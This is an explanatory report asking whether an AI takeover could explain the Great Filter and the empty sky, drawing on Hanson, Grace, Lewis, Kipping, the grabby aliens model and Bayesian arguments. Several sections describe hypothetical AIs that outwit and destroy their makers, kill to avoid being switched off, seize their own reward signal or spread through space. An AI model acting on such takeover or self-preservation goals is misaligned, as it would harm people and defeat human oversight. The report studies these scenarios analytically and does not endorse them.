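# Does AI takeover end intelligence or replace it? The Great Filter and the classification of AI risk

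## The question and the distinctions it depends on

The Great Filter is whatever makes it extremely improbable that dead matter gives rise to life that spreads lastingly and visibly through space. The economist Robin Hanson coined the term and set out the idea in *The Great Filter* (1998). He was responding to the old puzzle of why a vast and ancient universe seems, as far as anyone can tell, to have no other civilisations spreading through it. Artificial intelligence is one of many proposed causes. The astronomer Michael Garrett, among others, has suggested that civilisations tend to build advanced AI, which then tends to destroy them. Hanson and others object that an AI capable of destroying a civilisation could go on to settle the stars itself, in which case the sky should not look empty.

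On one imaginary planet, a war fought with very powerful weapons kills everything down to the microbes and leaves no working machines. On another, the inhabitants build an AI that kills them, and over the next million years its machines settle thousands of other stars and surround many of them with solar collectors. The inhabitants die out on both planets, but a distant astronomer would find nothing odd about the first and could hardly miss the machines spreading from the second. The two outcomes are the same disaster to someone who asks only whether the species survived, but not to someone trying to explain why we see no signs of other civilizations. In this report, an AI's *makers* are the biological species that built it, and a *successor* is an AI, or a population of AIs, that takes over from them.

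### The Fermi paradox

The physicist Enrico Fermi asked "Where is everybody?" during a conversation at Los Alamos in 1950. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, notes that this is only a question and credits David Viewing with first making the paradox explicit, in 1975. The argument is roughly that planets are common, the laws of physics and chemistry are the same everywhere, and life appeared early in Earth's history, so life should be common too. Technology took much longer to appear, about four billion years. But the Galaxy's rocky planets are about seven billion years old on average, so if evolution elsewhere moves at a similar pace, other technological species should have an average head start of about 2.5 billion years.

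Distance does little to explain why we see no alien civilisations, because a single one that wanted to expand could send out self-replicating probes. Each probe would land on a planet or asteroid, mine it, build copies of itself and send the copies on. In *Where Are They?* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculates that such probes, travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, could reach every planet in the Galaxy within a couple of million years. At a hundredth of the speed of light it might take twenty million years, which is still very little compared with the billions that evolution needs.

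Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, reserve "Fermi paradox" for the absence of visitors and use "Great Silence" for the lack of any technosignature, an observable sign of technology such as a radio signal or the waste heat of structures built around a star. The silence is much weaker evidence than the absence of visitors, as a calculation by Crawford shows. Suppose, very generously, that one technological civilisation arises in the Galaxy every year and that each lasts a thousand years. About a thousand would exist now, one for every hundred million stars, and the nearest would probably be several thousand light years away, plausibly out of reach of present searches, so the silence is compatible even with this many civilisations. But on the same assumption, about ten billion civilisations have come and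 gone over the Galaxy's history, roughly one for every ten stars, and none of them took Earth for its own purposes, because otherwise we would not be here with our evolutionary history intact.

One possible explanation is that aliens hide from us on purpose (the "zoo hypothesis"), though, as Crawford says, it is hard to see why many independent civilisations would all do so. Another is that there was never a paradox. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that the conflict arises because people use single numbers in their estimates for quantities about which they are wildly uncertain. Someone who took that uncertainty seriously would not have been confident of finding other civilisations, and so would not be surprised to find none. This argument doesn't rule out the improbable step, which may well exist.

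### Hanson's nine steps

Hanson turned the puzzle into a chain. He listed nine steps, as a best guess and without claiming that the list was complete:

1. a suitable star system, organic chemicals included
2. something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. simple single-celled life
4. complex single-celled life
5. sex
6. multicellular life
7. big-brained animals that use tools
8. humanity's present stage
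9. a colonisation explosion

He uses "explosion" to mean an expansion at close to the speed of light that fills nearly every place with usable matter or energy. The visible universe has about a billion trillion stars, and no explosion has reached us from any of them. At least one of the steps must therefore be far harder than it looks. His evidence is that nobody has dismantled Jupiter or the Sun, and that other galaxies look as they would if only natural processes had shaped them. This evidence is cruder than a radio search, so it is harder to explain away.

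Hanson counts about nine difficult biological steps (a finer count than the list above) and adds two more, starting on the right planet and not destroying ourselves soon. If one case in a hundred gets past each of these eleven steps, the odds of completing the whole path are one in $10^{22}$, roughly low enough to explain why the universe looks empty. A single hard step of ordinary size would not be enough, because even if life arose only once per galaxy, an explosion could already have reached us from any of a great many galaxies.

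The end of the chain matters more for AI than any of the steps leading to it. Hanson calls it "expanding lasting life". The life must expand, and change what it settles enough for others to notice. It must also last, which for him means becoming too widespread for a single disaster, such as a supernova, to end it. He uses "life" broadly enough to include machines, and the fast colonists he has in mind are machine intelligences weighing less than a kilogram, either artificial or copied from human minds. He counts ecological collapse as part of the filter only if it would come before our descendants could leave biology behind, for instance as machines. In a later post, *Our Likely Future Filter*, he describes the endpoint as an advanced civilisation "easily seen from far away". Neither phrase names a species or requires the colonists to be biologically related to whoever built the first rocket.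 Astronomers have moved in the same direction. Crawford, for example, prefers to speak of "technologically capable entities", partly because non-biological ones could turn out to be more common than the living things that preceded them.

### Is the filter behind us or ahead?

The filter is *early* if most of the improbability lies in steps Earth has already passed. In that case humanity is a rare success, and its descendants may be the first to break the silence. The filter is *late* if most of the improbability lies between the present stage and the explosion, in which case nearly every civilization that reaches our stage gets no further. The improbability can also be divided between past and future steps. Hanson thought most of the filter was probably biological, and therefore behind us.

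Hanson argues that we can't work out how hard each step was from how long it took on Earth. Imagine a burglar with one hour to pick five locks in order, by trial and error, where the locks would take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. He will nearly always fail. But in the rare hours when he opens all five, the last three take him about 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours on average, so a lock that should take 100 hours looks no harder than one that should take 10. We see only the equivalent of the successful burglaries, since nobody is around to study the planets where evolution got stuck. The fossil record can help us guess which steps were hard, and roughly even gaps between major innovations are what the model predicts, but we can't tell from it whether a step was hard enough to leave a universe empty.

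Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps at all. A step is usually judged hard because it seems to have happened only once, as with the origin of complex cells. But the first lineage to manage it may have crowded out later attempts, or other lineages may have managed it too and died out without leaving a trace. The long waits might reflect geology, with each innovation held up until the atmosphere or oceans could support it. Mills and colleagues offer this as a testable alternative and do not claim to have refuted the older model. If they are right, more of the filter's improbability must lie in the future, unless the silence does not need so large an explanation. They report that most people who search for alien technology think it doesn't, because searchers have examined so few of the sky's possible signals.

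This is also why Bostrom hopes that Mars is sterile. If life began independently on two planets around one star, it must begin easily, which rules out one of the best candidates for an early filter. Fossils of bacteria would be bad news, and the skeleton of a small mammal would be very bad news, because it would also rule out most of the other candidates. *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (2020) states the general rule that the closer discovered life is to our own stage of development, the worse the news.

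Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, wrote the argument as a formula and tested it. Let $N$ be the number of planets that could support life, perhaps $10^{22}$. Let $p$ be the chance that such a planet reaches our level, and $q$ the chance that a planet at our level goes on to produce a civilisation visible across the universe. The expected number of visible civilisations is $Npq$. We see none, so $Npq$ is probably not much more than 1, and $pq$ not much more than $10^{-22}$. If $p$ is that small, $q$ can take any value. If discoveries beyond Earth persuaded us that $p$ was about one in a million, $q$ could hardly exceed $10^{-16}$.

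Verendel and Häggström then split $p$ into the chance of primitive life and the chance of getting from there to us, and asked how finding primitive life on one planet should change the expected value of $q$. The answer depends on one's prior beliefs. When they treated the three chances (the two parts of $p$, and $q$) as independent and spread belief evenly between 0 and 1, the discovery lowered $q$. It also lowered $q$ when they gave more weight to very small values by spreading belief evenly over orders of magnitude down to $10^{-100}$. But the discovery raised $q$ when they assumed that the three chances rise and fall together, as they might if conditions in a universe generally either favor complexity or hinder it. They think perfect correlation is too extreme, though they also show that the result holds under a less extreme assumption. The conclusion that the discovery is bad news therefore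 depends on assuming that the ease of the early steps is little evidence about the ease of the later ones. That assumption seems reasonable for steps as different as the chemistry of the first cells and the politics of starfaring.

The quantity $q$ also ignores who does the spreading, so the machine planet counts as a success. A low $q$ threatens human lives only if staying invisible means dying. It may not, because Hanson mentions that travel between the stars may be practically impossible even for machines. We would then have a good chance of surviving, though we would probably never leave.

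Evidence from Mars has not yet shown whether life existed there. In September 2025 NASA described a rock sample that its Perseverance rover had taken from an ancient riverbed as the mission's best candidate for signs of ancient microbial life, according to JPL's *NASA Says Mars Rover Discovered Potential Biosignature Last Year* (2025). A closer study of the rock's carbon found similarities both to carbon from living things and to carbon from ordinary chemistry. Kyle Uckert, who co-led the study, says in Geo.tv's *Nasa rover takes a closer look at organic carbon on Mars* (2026) that it does not favour either origin and that laboratories on Earth need the samples. CP24's *NASA may already have proof life once existed on another planet* (2026) reported that the sample was still in a tube on Mars as of October 2026. Even clear evidence of Martian life would bear on the filter only if that life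 had started separately from life on Earth. Hanson notes that if life had travelled from one planet to the other, we would know little more than before.

### Three labels and four questions

Discussions of AI and the filter often run three labels together.

- *Extinction* is the death of the last member of a species.
- A *filter* is an obstacle that stops nearly every planet from producing life that spreads lastingly and visibly.
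- An *existential catastrophe* is the permanent loss of most of the good future that was possible, whether or not anyone dies out.

It is easy to see how the confusion starts. Bostrom's essay describes an effective late filter as a terminal cataclysm, "an existential catastrophe", and then gives a list of existential risks on which nuclear war, a permanent totalitarian regime and a superintelligent AI with destructive goals all appear. Those might all be terrible. They would not all leave the same sky. (Philosophers also word the definition of existential risk in different ways, which turns out to matter for AI.)

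A species can die out without a filter, as the makers on the machine planet did. Even on a planet with no AI, killing everyone may not be enough to count as a filter. In *Our Likely Future Filter*, Hanson counts a catastrophe as part of the filter only if Earth fails to produce another civilisation in the roughly half billion years it can still support advanced life. He thinks a full-scale nuclear war today would not meet that condition, which is why the war planet had to lose its microbes as well.

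A filter can also exist without extinction. In that post, Hanson worries most about a stable world government that never lets anyone leave to settle other stars. Its subjects might live on for hundreds of millions of years, but from a distance their planet would look much like one where nothing had ever evolved.

A filter also has to work almost everywhere. Bostrom argues that asteroids and supervolcanoes would miss some civilisations by luck, and those civilisations could then fill the Galaxy. If a million planets reached our stage and war sterilised 99% of them, ten thousand would be left. Bostrom thinks the most likely candidate is a technology that virtually every advanced civilisation discovers and almost none survives. A *filter-style cause* is an event on one planet that stops a civilisation and everything descended from it, including machines, from spreading visibly. Such a cause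 explains the empty sky only if nearly every civilisation meets it or another cause with the same effect.

Four questions distinguish the possible outcomes of advanced AI: whether its makers die out, whether any intelligence persists, whether that intelligence spreads visibly, and whether what persists is worth having.

| | Makers die out? | Intelligence persists? | Spreads visibly? | Worth having? |
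|---|---|---|---|---|
| War planet | Yes | No | No | Nothing persists |
| Machine planet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the machines |
| Planet under a government that forbids leaving | No | Yes | No | Depends on life there |

The war planet has suffered a *sterile extinction*, in which neither the makers nor any successor survives. Every label applies to it: its species is extinct, the war was a filter-style cause, and whatever good future the planet had is gone. The machine planet has undergone a *replacement*, in which the makers die out or lose control while a successor continues. The first question has the same answer there as on the war planet, but the next two have the opposite answers, so the machine planet's species is certainly extinct and there was no filter-style cause.

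Whether the machine planet has also suffered an existential catastrophe depends on the fourth question, which no telescope could answer. If the machines feel nothing and use the stars for something pointless, most of what was worth hoping for has been lost, even though neighbouring civilisations could see the machines' activity. If the machines lead rich and happy lives, some people would say that the future turned out well even though the makers' deaths were a crime.

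## An AI that destroys its makers and spreads through space

People who fear an AI takeover usually imagine something like the machine planet. The AI outwits its makers, gets rid of them and puts everything within reach to its own uses. Hanson and several later writers think that an AI of this kind, however terrible, can't be the reason the sky looks empty. Their argument goes roughly like this:

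1. An AI that had destroyed its makers would have a use for more matter and energy than its own star system provides.
2. It could travel to other stars, or send machines there.
3. What it did there would be visible from very far away.
4. We see nothing of the kind.
5. So very few such AIs, perhaps none, have arisen anywhere we could see them.
6. AI takeovers could account for the silence only if they had happened on a great many planets. So something else accounts for it.

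The first three premises don't have to be true of every AI. Suppose that $M$ civilisations in the observable universe have lost their planets to AI, and that a share $e$ of those AIs expanded visibly. As with Verendel and Häggström's $Npq$, the product $Me$ is probably not much more than 1. If one in a million of their $10^{22}$ planets reached our level, and AI destroyed nearly all of those civilisations, then no more than about one AI in $10^{16}$ can have expanded visibly. Anyone who holds AI responsible for the silence must therefore explain why practically every AI doesn't expand visibly, because a few exceptions would be enough to fill the sky with visible activity.

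### How the argument developed

Hanson's 1998 essay already contained most of this argument. It counts machine intelligences among the colonists, and none of its nine steps depends on whether the machines first killed their makers.

Katja Grace applied this to AI in *SIA says AI is no big threat* (2010). If an AI on Earth escaped human control and rearranged the reachable universe, she wrote, this "would constitute an instance of our star passing the entire Great Filter". We would also be the first in roughly our past light cone (the region from which light has had time to reach us) to get that far, since any predecessor would have rearranged our part of the universe too. SIA is the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses in proportion to how many observers in our situation they imply. Grace used it to draw conclusions about the danger from AI on Earth, but the point about the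 filter doesn't depend on it.

Hanson credited her in *Beware Future Filters* (2010), where he asked which existential risks from a survey by Bostrom could be part of a filter that still lies ahead. He ruled out any powerful unfriendly AI that would leave a visible mark, because "we'd see the paperclips out there". (An AI that turns everything into paperclips is the stock example of a highly capable system with a pointless goal.) He also ruled out the risk that our descendants' values drift away from ours, and fast-spreading swarms of self-replicating nanomachines, but not slow ones. He kept engineered pandemics, nuclear war, sudden extreme climate change and a totalitarian order that ends growth. The exclusion of drifting values shows that his reasoning has little to do with AI in particular, since he was asking whether anything would spread through space, whatever its values.

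Gregory Lewis reached the same conclusion a couple of years after Grace, starting from a remark in another of Hanson's posts. Hanson had said that we must take seriously the chance of some disaster that destroys a civilisation's ability or inclination to make visible use of the resources around it, adding in parentheses that "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". In *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, which he republished in 2015 as *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, Lewis concluded that an unfriendly AI is itself a case of the expanding, lasting life that we fail to observe. He also noted that if such AIs were common, we might not be here to look, because one of them would have wiped us out.

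People who think AI is dangerous have also accepted this argument. One commenter under Lewis's post wrote that, as far as they knew, people around the Singularity Institute, an early organisation focused on the dangers of AI, had always believed that unfriendly AI makes the filter more puzzling. Hanson applies the same test of visibility in *Our Likely Future Filter*.

### Would an AI have any use for the stars?

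More matter and energy would help AIs with very different goals. An AI that makes paperclips can make more of them with more metal, and one that proves theorems can prove more with more energy to run its computers. One whose only aim is to keep running as long as possible will eventually need a new star. Hanson made the same point about people in 1998, writing that even "navel-gazing virtual reality addicts" would want mass and energy for better computers, and would want to spread out in case of a local disaster.

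Hanson's main reason for expecting expansion, though, is competition, which carries over to AI less easily. A few members of one species are enough to settle an empty niche, even if all the others stay at home, and the settlers soon outnumber the rest. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) repeats the argument and adds that individual motives hardly matter once this kind of selection is at work. But Hanson's 1998 essay requires that the society be competitive enough to let many of its members hold and act on different views. A population of rival AIs would meet that condition, but a single AI in full control of its planet might not, since there would be no dissenting minority to leave. Copies of it scattered over many light years might drift apart and begin to compete, but only after the first of them had left home. Whether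 a single AI expands at all therefore depends almost entirely on its goals.

Some goals are bounded. One commenter under Lewis's post described an AI that cares only about its own reward signal. It could seize control of the signal, build whatever defences it needed, and stop. Other AIs might aim to make a fixed number of things or keep one planet in a particular condition. An AI might also aim to finish a task by a certain date, after which it would have no reason to act.

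However, a limited goal doesn't always limit the resources an AI would use to pursue it. An AI that must keep one planet exactly as it is for as long as possible has reason to deal with threats from neighbouring stars and to fetch fuel when its own star fades. One that must make exactly a million paperclips might keep using energy to recount them, unless its makers also limited how certain it had to be. Keeping an AI from spreading through space requires goals that limit its territory or its effort, and a limit on how much it produces may not limit either.

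There is also reason to think that AIs that destroy their makers will have more ambitious goals than AIs in general, because an AI that needs little has little to gain from a takeover. The exceptions are AIs that kill only to avoid being switched off, for which a single planet could be enough. Such AIs are conceivable, but it is much harder to see why fewer than one takeover in $10^{16}$ would involve any other kind.

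*The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) offers another reason why machines might not carry on after their makers. It attributes the silence to declining populations. Because machines could outlast those populations, it then restates the Fermi paradox as the question of why we don't see machines and AIs colonising the Galaxy. It answers that machines probably never become conscious and so remain tools. But if just one of those civilisations had built a self-copying probe, the probe would not have needed to be conscious to keep copying itself after its builders had gone.

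### Travel and traces

The premise about travel requires only machines that can reach a nearby star and reproduce there. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) reports the argument that once a civilisation has such machines, any later filter becomes irrelevant to the Fermi paradox, because the probes carry on whatever happens to the civilisation. Kipping notes in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) that humanity could plausibly achieve a tenth of the speed of light in a few decades. For journeys between galaxies, he cites 2013 work by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, who estimated that launching probes to every galaxy within reach would take about six hours of the Sun's energy output.

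A commenter under Lewis's post objected that the smallest industrial base able to sustain itself, with all its mining, recycling and expertise, might be too large to fit into any ship, in which case civilisations would expand only as far as they could send spare parts. Forecasters often pass quickly over such matters when they write about AI. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who argues that a large population of superhuman AIs could develop spacecraft that travel near the speed of light within a year or two. It calls for closer thought about what it takes to build a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of solar collectors around a star. How long an AI needs to prepare hardly matters for the Great Filter, though, because even a million years is only 1/2,500 of the average head start of 2.5 billion years that Crawford estimates.

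Even if nothing could cross the space between the stars, AI would not be the filter, because its makers couldn't have crossed it either. The sky would have been just as empty if they had survived. AI can explain the silence only if AIs spread less, or less visibly, than their makers would have, so I think the premise about goals needs the most careful examination.

Hanson lists several traces of colonization that an astronomer could detect. A small amount of nuclear waste dropped into a star changes its spectrum. Asteroids turned into solar collectors block part of a star's light, and he thinks that still more advanced colonists may enclose or dismantle whole stars well within a million years of arriving. He allows one exception: the ideal arrangement of matter might look natural or be invisible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) proposes that machine industry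 may fit this exception.

### Machines that arrive just behind their own light

A more serious difficulty came up in the comments under Lewis's post. The machines might be perfectly visible and yet so fast that hardly anyone sees them coming. If they set out from a distance $D$ at speed $v$, their light arrives after $D/c$ and they arrive after $D/v$, so the warning time is

$$D\left(\frac{1}{v}-\frac{1}{c}\right).$$

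Machines travelling at 0.999 of the speed of light would take about 100,100 years to cross 100,000 light years, roughly the width of the Galaxy, while light would take 100,000. Someone on the far side would therefore see the first sign of the machines only about a century before they arrived. The commenter guessed that a civilisation builds a superintelligence fewer than 200 years after it becomes detectable, so detecting the civilisation earlier would add little warning.

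The machines leave no observers in the places they reach, so anyone who wonders why the sky is silent lives somewhere they haven't reached. If they travel almost as fast as light, nearly all of those places are also too far away for the machines' light to have arrived. A young civilisation would therefore probably see nothing even if every other civilisation in the universe had built an expanding AI.

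How much this helps depends on the machines' speed, $v$. At a time $t$ after the launch, light from it has filled a sphere of radius $ct$, and the machines have filled one of radius $vt$. Someone could still watch them approach from a fraction $1-(v/c)^3$ of the larger sphere. The figures below ignore the expansion of the universe.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Warning over 100,000 light years | Warning over a billion light years | Share of the lit sphere still unoccupied |
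|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 900,000 years | 9 billion years | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 100,000 years | 1 billion years | 87.5% |
| 0.9 | 11,000 years | 110 million years | 27% |
| 0.99 | 1,000 years | 10 million years | 3% |
| 0.999 | 100 years | 1 million years | 0.3% |

Other commenters doubted the engineering. Gas and dust might destroy a probe at such speeds, and nobody had a convincing way to stop one at its destination. The first commenter answered that particle accelerators already push matter far closer to light speed, though only as single particles. Another objected that 0.999 of the speed of light wasn't fast enough, since machines from distant galaxies would be in view for a very long time. The table supports this, but a million years is short compared with the billion-year journey, and few civilisations would happen to arise in that million years.

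Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, reaches a similar result with a model that includes the expansion of the universe. In that model, civilisations could already fill a substantial fraction of the universe without any being visible beyond the Milky Way. The objection doesn't require every civilisation to choose the same speed by coincidence, because any ambitious civilisation would probably run into much the same practical speed limit, according to *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020). An empty sky is therefore good evidence against slow expanders but not against very fast ones.

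### Why fast machines can't be common either

The reply is that fast machines would still have affected when civilisations like ours appear. If expanding AIs were common, they would long ago have occupied most of the places where life could evolve. Few young civilisations would arise late in the history of the universe, and the great majority of those that ever saw an empty sky would have done so much earlier than we do. The commenter who raised the objection admitted that this was worrying.

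There was certainly time. Kipping points to five small planets around the star Kepler-444 that are about 11 billion years old. If life there had taken as long as it did here, somebody could have launched machines 6.5 billion years ago, two billion years before the Earth formed. He asks how rare launches must be for much of the universe to remain untouched, using only a launch rate, a speed and a starting date. In a universe that doesn't expand, the expected number of launches close enough and early enough to have reached a given galaxy is approximately

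$$X=\frac{\pi}{3}\,n\lambda u^3T^4,$$

where $n$ is the number of galaxies per unit of volume, $\lambda$ the rate of launches per galaxy, $u$ the speed of the machines and $T$ the time since launches became possible. The chance that the galaxy is still untouched is $e^{-X}$. Kipping's full calculation allows for cosmic expansion, which slows the machines' progress.

If launches were possible from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, machines travelling at a tenth of light speed would have filled half the universe by now even if only one galaxy in a million had ever launched any. Near light speed, one galaxy in a billion would be enough, or about one star in $10^{20}$. The number of launches needed falls with the cube of the speed, so machines ten times as fast need only a thousandth as many. The change from a half-full universe to a nearly full one is also abrupt, because ten times as many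 launches raise the filled share from 50% to 99.9%.

Expanding AIs could therefore stay unseen if they move fast enough, but they are still not a good explanation of the silence. A filter has to stop an enormous number of civilisations, and if even one galaxy in a thousand had produced a fast takeover AI billions of years ago, we would almost certainly not be here. One reply, which Kipping takes seriously, is that we were bound to find ourselves in an untouched region, however small. He says that if we reason as though we were a random sample of the observers who actually exist, we can learn little from our existence about how full the universe is. The self-indication assumption leads to a different answer. If civilisations like ours become more common in proportion to launches, their number is proportional to $\lambda e^{-k\lambda}$, where $k$ depends on the speed and the time available.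 That number is greatest when the machines have filled about 63% of the universe. Both lines of reasoning take the present date as given, which Kipping calls dubious, and the reply about late civilisations depends on that date. When he roughly weighs other dates as well, the result favours universes in which launches are common and space fills up quickly, though he says a full calculation would need a more complex model.

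### The grabby aliens model

Hanson and colleagues use the date to estimate how common expanders are. They call a civilisation *grabby* if it spreads in every direction at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it takes, and never dies out unless other grabby civilisations displace it. Its expansion stops where it meets another grabby civilisation. The definition does not require a civilisation to be biological, so the successor on the machine planet would qualify.

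They begin with the puzzle that humanity looks early, which seems to point the other way. If evolution must get through $n$ hard steps, the chance of finishing within a time $t$ grows as $t^n$. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand, so most advanced life should appear around long-lived stars in the far future. Even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, six hard steps put us among about the earliest 11% of civilisations. If small stars are as suitable as large ones and planets can last more than a trillion years, we are in the earliest 1%.

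Grabby civilisations, which expand through space, would explain why humanity appeared so early. Once they have filled the universe, no civilisation can arise in unoccupied space, so any that does must arise before then. Humanity appeared later than we would expect if grabby civilisations were common and earlier than we would expect if there were none, so an intermediate number would fit.

The model has three parameters. The first is the power $n$, which Hanson and colleagues estimate to be between 3 and 12, with a middle value of 6, based on the history of life on Earth. The second sets how often grabby civilisations appear. They estimate it by treating our own date as a typical one for a grabby civilisation to begin. This doesn't assume that we will become grabby. They compare it to judging a strange planet's gravity from how high you could probably jump there, which works even if you never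 jump.

Hanson and colleagues use the near-light-speed objection to estimate the third parameter, the speed of expansion. On average, when a new grabby civilisation begins, others already hold between a third and a half of the universe. Their territories would typically look much larger than the full Moon, so we could hardly have missed them. If they expand at half the speed of light and $n=6$, at least three quarters of new civilisations can already see another. At three quarters of the speed of light and $n=12$, at least a quarter see none. Since we see none, they infer that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light.

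They estimate that such civilisations hold 40 to 50% of the universe's volume now, and that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our own descendants expand too, they could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

The weakest assumption behind these numbers is that of hard steps, which Mills and colleagues dispute. Without hard steps, our earliness is largely no longer a puzzle, which removes one reason to believe in the deadline. Kipping's cruder limit doesn't depend on hard steps. The speed estimate also fails if grabby civilisations change the look of their territory only slightly. In that case, Hanson and colleagues suggest, astronomers could search for faint circular borders in the sky.

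The model also allows for *quiet* civilisations, which never become grabby. At the middle value of $n$, we should expect our Galaxy to have had even one quiet civilisation before now only if more than ten thousand stay quiet for each one that turns grabby. One of the model's creators asked his Twitter followers what the ratio of quiet to grabby was for humanity, and the median answer was about 2.5. A takeover AI that spreads lowers the ratio, because it adds a grabby civilisation even though its makers are dead. Only AIs that stay at home, or that don't survive the disaster they cause, can raise it.

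## What an empty sky implies about the risk from AI

Some people who fear an AI takeover also suspect that the Great Filter lies ahead of us. A forecaster might put 60% on such a late filter and 50% on a takeover by an AI that would go on to spread visibly. Either number might be reasonable alone, but together they are inconsistent. If the filter is late, almost no civilisation at our level ever produces a visible expansion, including one by machines that killed their makers. Assuming Earth is fairly typical, such a takeover then has almost no chance of happening, so nearly all of the 50% has to fit into the 40% left for an early filter. A takeover probability of 30% would fit, but the forecaster would then have to think takeover 75% likely if the filter is early.

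In *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, Lewis argues that the more confident you are that the filter lies ahead, the less you should worry about hostile AI. Conversely, if you are sure that hostile AI is the main danger, you should think that most of the filter is behind us. He thinks a high risk from AI is compatible with an early filter. A planet might have one chance in $10^{100}$ of producing intelligent life, and that life might still have only one chance in ten of getting safely through the arrival of superintelligence. One commenter under *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* pointed out that if the filter is late and AI isn't the cause, some danger that nobody has identified must be much likelier than an AI takeover.

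In *When two existential risks are better than one*, the economist James Miller (2018) starts from the same conflict. He builds Bayesian models, which adjust the probability of each hypothesis according to how well it predicted the evidence. In his models, we know that we face at most one of two perils, the filter or an unfriendly AI, but we may still find evidence for each. He concludes that we should possibly be more optimistic about our long-term survival if we find convincing evidence for both than if we find it for only one.

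A simple model, with invented numbers and not one of Miller's, shows how this can happen. Suppose we start with a 10% chance that a late filter will stop us, a 10% chance of an AI takeover and an 80% chance of neither. There is a 90% chance that our methods for judging such dangers are sound, in which case they raise an alarm about a danger exactly when it is real. There is a 10% chance that they are worthless, in which case a separate coin toss decides each alarm. An alarm about one danger alone cuts our chance of escaping both from 80% to 17%. But if we hear both alarms, our methods must be worthless, because at most one danger is real and sound methods would never raise both. The alarms then tell us nothing about either danger, so our chance of escape returns to 80%.

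The effect disappears if the two alarms work independently. If each sounds 90% of the time when its danger is real and 10% of the time when it isn't, our chance of escape is 31% if we hear both and 47% if we hear only one. So the "possibly" in Miller's conclusion matters. A forecaster who reached both fears through the same kind of speculative reasoning has some reason to trust that reasoning less, but one with separate and solid grounds for each fear has no reason to be more optimistic.

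### A worked example

How far should the empty sky itself change the forecaster's mind? Let $C$ be the expected number of past civilisations that reached our level within view, meaning near enough and early enough for us to have seen any visible expansion they started. Let $t$ be the chance that each of them produced one, whether its makers or its machines did the expanding. The expected number of visible expansions is $Ct$. If the civilisations developed independently, the chance that we see none is about

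$$e^{-Ct}.$$

This is the same structure as the $Npq$ of Verendel and Häggström, with $C$ in place of $Np$ and $t$ in place of $q$.

Suppose the forecaster knows neither quantity. $C$ could be 1,000 or 0.01, and $t$ could be 0.1 or 0.001. If $C$ is 0.01, we are probably the first. The forecaster considers all four combinations equally likely and then looks at the sky.

| $C$ | $t$ | Chance of an empty sky | Probability before looking | Probability after looking |
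|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | $4\times10^{-44}$ | 25% | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 37% | 25% | 15.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 99.9% | 25% | 42.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 99.999% | 25% | 42.2% |

The probability that $t$ is 0.1 has fallen only from 50% to about 42%. The empty sky rules out one of the two worlds in which expansion is common among civilisations, because in that world we should have seen about a hundred expansions. In the other, there were hardly any civilisations to expand, so we would expect an empty sky. The forecaster has mostly learned about $C$, as the probability that civilisations were common has fallen from 50% to 15.5%.

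Lowering the smaller $t$ would make little difference. Even if it were zero, the probability of the higher $t$ would fall only to a third. Confidence that civilisations were common has more effect. A forecaster who began 90% sure that $C$ was 1,000 would end up giving the higher $t$ a probability of about 19%, and one who knew that $C$ was 1,000 would have to rule it out. Whether the silence is evidence about anyone's future therefore depends on how sure we can be that other civilisations got as far as we have.

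### How little we know about the early steps

Sandberg and colleagues argue that we can't be at all sure. They begin with a toy model in which nine factors, multiplied together, give the chance that a star produces a civilisation. Each factor could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine gives one chance in a billion per star. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that means a hundred civilisations on average, and the chance of finding none is about $4\times10^{-44}$, the same as in the first row of the table. But if you draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy comes out empty about 21% of the time, because a few low draws are enough to make the product tiny. Using only midpoints leaves those cases out.

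Sandberg and colleagues' full model uses the Drake equation, a standard way to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy. It multiplies the rate of star formation by the share of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets per system, the shares of those planets that develop life, then intelligence, then detectable technology, and the number of years a civilisation stays detectable. The origin of life is by far the most uncertain part. Nobody knows how much suitable chemistry a young planet contains or how often it produces something that can reproduce and evolve. They give the rate a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude and centre it on one origin of life per habitable planet, a generous figure they chose because it makes their case harder.

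This model gives the Galaxy a mean of 27 million civilisations but a median of 0.32, because a minority of very crowded possibilities pulls up the average. Before accounting for observations of the sky, it gives a 52% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. When Sandberg and colleagues set every other factor to the most optimistic value in the literature, those chances were still 41% and 32%. They also recombined other researchers' published estimates of each factor at random, which relies less on their own judgement, and got 30% and 10%.

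An empty galaxy should not surprise anyone with such beliefs, and they do not need a late filter to explain it. Finding no sign of others does raise the chance that we are alone, but how much depends on the evidence. A failed search of a thousand stars raises the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy from 52% to 53%. If nobody has ever settled our part of the Galaxy, that chance rises to 99.6%, and the chance that we are alone in the observable universe rises to 85%.

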